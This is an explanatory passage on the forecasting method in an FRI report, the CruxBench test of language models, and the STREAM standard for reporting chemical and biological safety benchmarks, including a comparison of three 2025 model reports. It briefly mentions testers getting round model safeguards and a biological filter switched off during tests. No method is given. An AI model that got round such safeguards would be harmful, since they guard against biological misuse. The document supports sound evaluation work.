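The experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, since rating each question meant reading long conditions, doing some research and making two difficult estimates. The colleagues who stood in for them in the first round were poor substitutes. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the scores the experts later gave. The experts ranked a question about AI systems buying goods on their own second, although it had been picked at random from the bottom half of the colleagues' rankings.

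McCaslin and colleagues describe the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn against giving them much weight. They recommend the full process only for important subjects with generous research budgets. For other uses, they suggest shorter interviews that each yield one or two questions, which language models or paid members of the public would help write and filter.

### Later use

FRI opened its most informative questions to the public when it released the report in August 2024. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series that runs until 2100, anyone can estimate the risk of extinction from AI, the chances of four of the events, and what that risk would be if each event did or did not happen. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full interview process.

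*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used the same scoring method to test how well language models can find informative questions. The researchers gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, along with recent news articles. For each question, a model had to propose a nearer-term one that would resolve within 30 days. The researchers then used the Kullback–Leibler measure to see how far the market price moved when the answer came out. Karger and two other FRI researchers co-wrote the paper, which credits the measure to a related FRI study of people who disagree about AI risk, not to McCaslin's report.

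This avoids the main weakness of the 2024 study, because nobody has to guess how a future event would change their own mind. But prices also move for unrelated reasons, and the method only works with a market that will settle fairly soon, so it can't be used for the question of extinction by 2100.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The test leaves out the newest models because their training data may include the answers.

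Small differences in wording had large effects. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price moved by 0.135 bits when they made two arrests. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed asking whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests, and the price moved by only 0.002 bits.

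## A standard for reporting AI safety tests, 2025 to the present

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published a year after FRI's report on conditional trees, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what AI developers should disclose about their safety tests, starting with those for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, listed as "Independent", had seven co-authors. Jide Alaga and Chris Painter were at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe were at SecureBio, which designs biosecurity tests. Tom Reed and Luca Righetti were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Rishi Bommasani was at Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research.

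### What model reports leave out

Leading developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack. They publish the results in a model report, also called a model card or system card, and cite those results to support claims about how risky the model is. McCaslin and colleagues argue that these reports often omit information that outsiders need to judge such claims.

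A developer may write that a model scores above the human average without explaining who the humans were. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards made it refuse to answer, or that the testers did not try hard enough to get its best performance. Developers also alter published tests, which can make the tests more realistic, but readers cannot compare the scores unless the report explains the change. Safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to interpret results before a release, which makes mistakes more likely.

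Other fields have dealt with similar problems by agreeing on what a report must contain. Medical researchers have the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials, and machine learning conferences have used a reproducibility checklist since 2019.

STREAM grew out of a checklist that Righetti published in 2024. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, then combined their drafts and sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a late draft on two recent model reports, and the team clarified the criteria in response to their feedback.

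The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for weaknesses. It also leaves out uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI help than without it, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on reporting them. The team chose chemical and biological risks because national security and law enforcement experts have studied them thoroughly, and there seemed to be more agreement than in most other areas about which AI capabilities would be worrying.

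### The 28 criteria

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test relates to, which scores would cause or remove concern, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out its best performance |
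| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores for comparison, or a reason for having none and an alternative |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusions, what would have changed them, expected progress, time for review, and disagreements |

Some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, three apply only when a model does, and the baseline criteria depend on whether there is a human comparison. A test with one kind of grader therefore has to meet at most 23 criteria.

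Under one criterion, developers should forecast how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or over 12 to 24 months if they will release the model openly. For full credit, they must also estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold.

Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details for full credit. A report earns one point if it gives the whole minimum and most or all of the further details, half a point if it gives only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must fully satisfy every criterion to allow independent scrutiny, but they give half points to recognize honest, incomplete efforts. Information counts only if it appears in the model report, even if the test's designers have already published it elsewhere.

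The paper gives a model answer for each criterion and a three-page fill-in-the-blank template. One part of the template covers details shared by all the tests, such as the model versions, and the other covers each test separately. The team wanted the standard to add little work beyond running a rigorous test, and found a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

### One criterion at three levels

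One of the baseline criteria concerns human scores. The table shows how three versions of the same passage would fare, using invented figures from the paper's examples.

| Credit | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| None | The model performed below expert level. |
| Half | Experts scored 62% on average. |
| Full | Experts scored 62% on average (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%). The report gives averages for both experts and model so that readers can compare them. Experts took the whole test, but in a survey form with text boxes. |

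The extra detail affects what a reader can conclude. In another of the paper's examples, a model averages 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. If it took the same test, the half-credit version would show only that experts were 14.7 points ahead. With both intervals, a reader can combine the two margins of error, 5.2 and 10.3 points:

√(5.2² + 10.3²) ≈ 11.5 points.

The experts are therefore very likely ahead of the model, and their true lead is probably between about 3 and 26 points.

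Two more criteria cover the people who took the test. One requires reporting their number and qualifications and, for full credit, how the testers recruited them. The other requires reporting the time and resources they had and, for full credit, their incentives and the time they spent on a typical question. Rushed or poorly motivated experts will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In *Position*, a paper on human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that comparisons between people and AI mean little unless the human testing is rigorous and transparent.

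### Clear reports of weak tests

McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can meet the standard even if its tests and risk assessments are badly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to find the flaws. They warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The standard's benefit therefore depends on capable people reading the reports and on developers having some reason to respond.

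The weakness of the tests themselves is a serious problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It concluded that benchmarks quickly become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and that their implications for real risk are uncertain. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which beat every expert score on SecureBio's fixed tests of knowledge. A perfectly reported human baseline would confirm that result but not show how much the model could help a beginner in practice.

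STREAM partly allows for this. A developer may leave out human scores if models are already far ahead of experts, but must explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if the comparison is with earlier models, each new model may look like a small step from the last while the absolute level of ability becomes alarming. They suggest that a panel of experts could set thresholds of concern instead.

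### Details that could help an attacker

Reports can also do harm by describing how a model might assist an attack or how testers got around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* that publishing biological safety tests may increase the risks the tests are meant to measure, and proposes three tiers of disclosure.

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. It can also black out the sensitive parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

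This answers most of the objection, but readers then have to trust the third party, which needs enough expertise to find problems and enough independence to report them. SecureBio's rule for its own assessments would help. Developers may not redact its results to hide poor findings, and when SecureBio itself redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

### Three reports from spring 2025

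*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) was the first published use of STREAM to compare developers. It examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The title page again lists McCaslin as "Independent" and Reed and Righetti at GovAI. The developers published all three reports between April and June, before STREAM existed, so the comparison measures their reporting habits, not their willingness to follow the standard.

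For most of the tests, two of the authors independently graded the report against each criterion and wrote down their reasons. For Gemini, only one did so at first because time was short. All three then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

They counted 23 criteria. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of the 16, at least one met it fully. No report met the other seven. Reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and only 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test for Claude met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. An outside rating published that July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous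 Capability Evaluations* (2025), likewise rated the level of detail as high in Anthropic's report and moderate in Google DeepMind's.

The developers often left out different information. All three used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for this test but no human scores, while the other two reports gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues concluded that each company could improve its reporting by copying what the others already did.

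For Gemini, they added published expert scores to the company's chart, which had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. The new version showed Gemini ahead of experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three, which is much more informative than showing that it improved on its predecessors. They noted that one comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. This probably makes the model look better than it should.

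The o3 report shows how much a small change in a test can matter. OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends requiring models to find all the correct answers, and when it ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have noted the difference at the time.

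No report included a sample question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a clear account of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A sample question is easy to add. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions, and publishing one of them, partly blacked out, would have given readers some idea of the test's difficulty. Explaining what results would change the conclusion is harder, because developers may weigh many kinds of evidence together without a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of worrying results in advance, which they could still revise later.

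These figures are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because the authors deliberately chose reports with more detail than most, and some other companies had published no report for their main models or too little to compare. All three authors had also helped write the standard they were applying. They acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades, even with the detailed rubric. Their general impression was that model reports had become more detailed.

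### Uptake in 2026

No second version of STREAM has been found, nor has any public statement by a developer that it used the standard to write a model report. Some assessments contain the kind of information STREAM requires. For example, SecureBio gave the dates of its access to GPT-5.5 and disclosed that a filter on biological content was switched off during the tests. But two of STREAM's authors came from SecureBio, and the organization may well have reported these details without the standard.

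Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, list STREAM among earlier reporting frameworks that cover only part of the process. They argue that most such frameworks remain proposals, partly because filling in new forms takes effort and repeats work developers have already done for their model reports. Their alternative collects information automatically from existing sources. They applied it to 101,843 results from many kinds of benchmark and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result.

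That finding supports STREAM's diagnosis, although most of those benchmarks are unrelated to dangerous capabilities. It also suggests that a voluntary checklist may not be enough. But automatic collection cannot recover information that a developer never published, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a work called "STREAM: Structured reporting for evaluations of AI models". This may be a garbled reference to McCaslin's standard.

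Government institutes have been writing guidance on the same subject, and two of their documents do not cite STREAM. One is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, support it through their institutes. It advises outside evaluators on automated tests, and its bibliography of 27 works does not include STREAM. The other is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post that Canada's industry department, ISED, published for the same network.

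Both rely instead on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. The Canadian post also points to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Much of the Canadian advice nevertheless matches STREAM. ISED wants evaluators to explain the purpose of a test, specify the model and its settings, report uncertainty, and share sensitive details only with trusted parties. It also asks them to disclose conflicts of interest. These ideas were already common in work on AI testing, so the overlap does not show that STREAM influenced the post.

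No work by McCaslin from 2026 has turned up. The most recent dated affiliation found is "Independent", on the October 2025 comparison.
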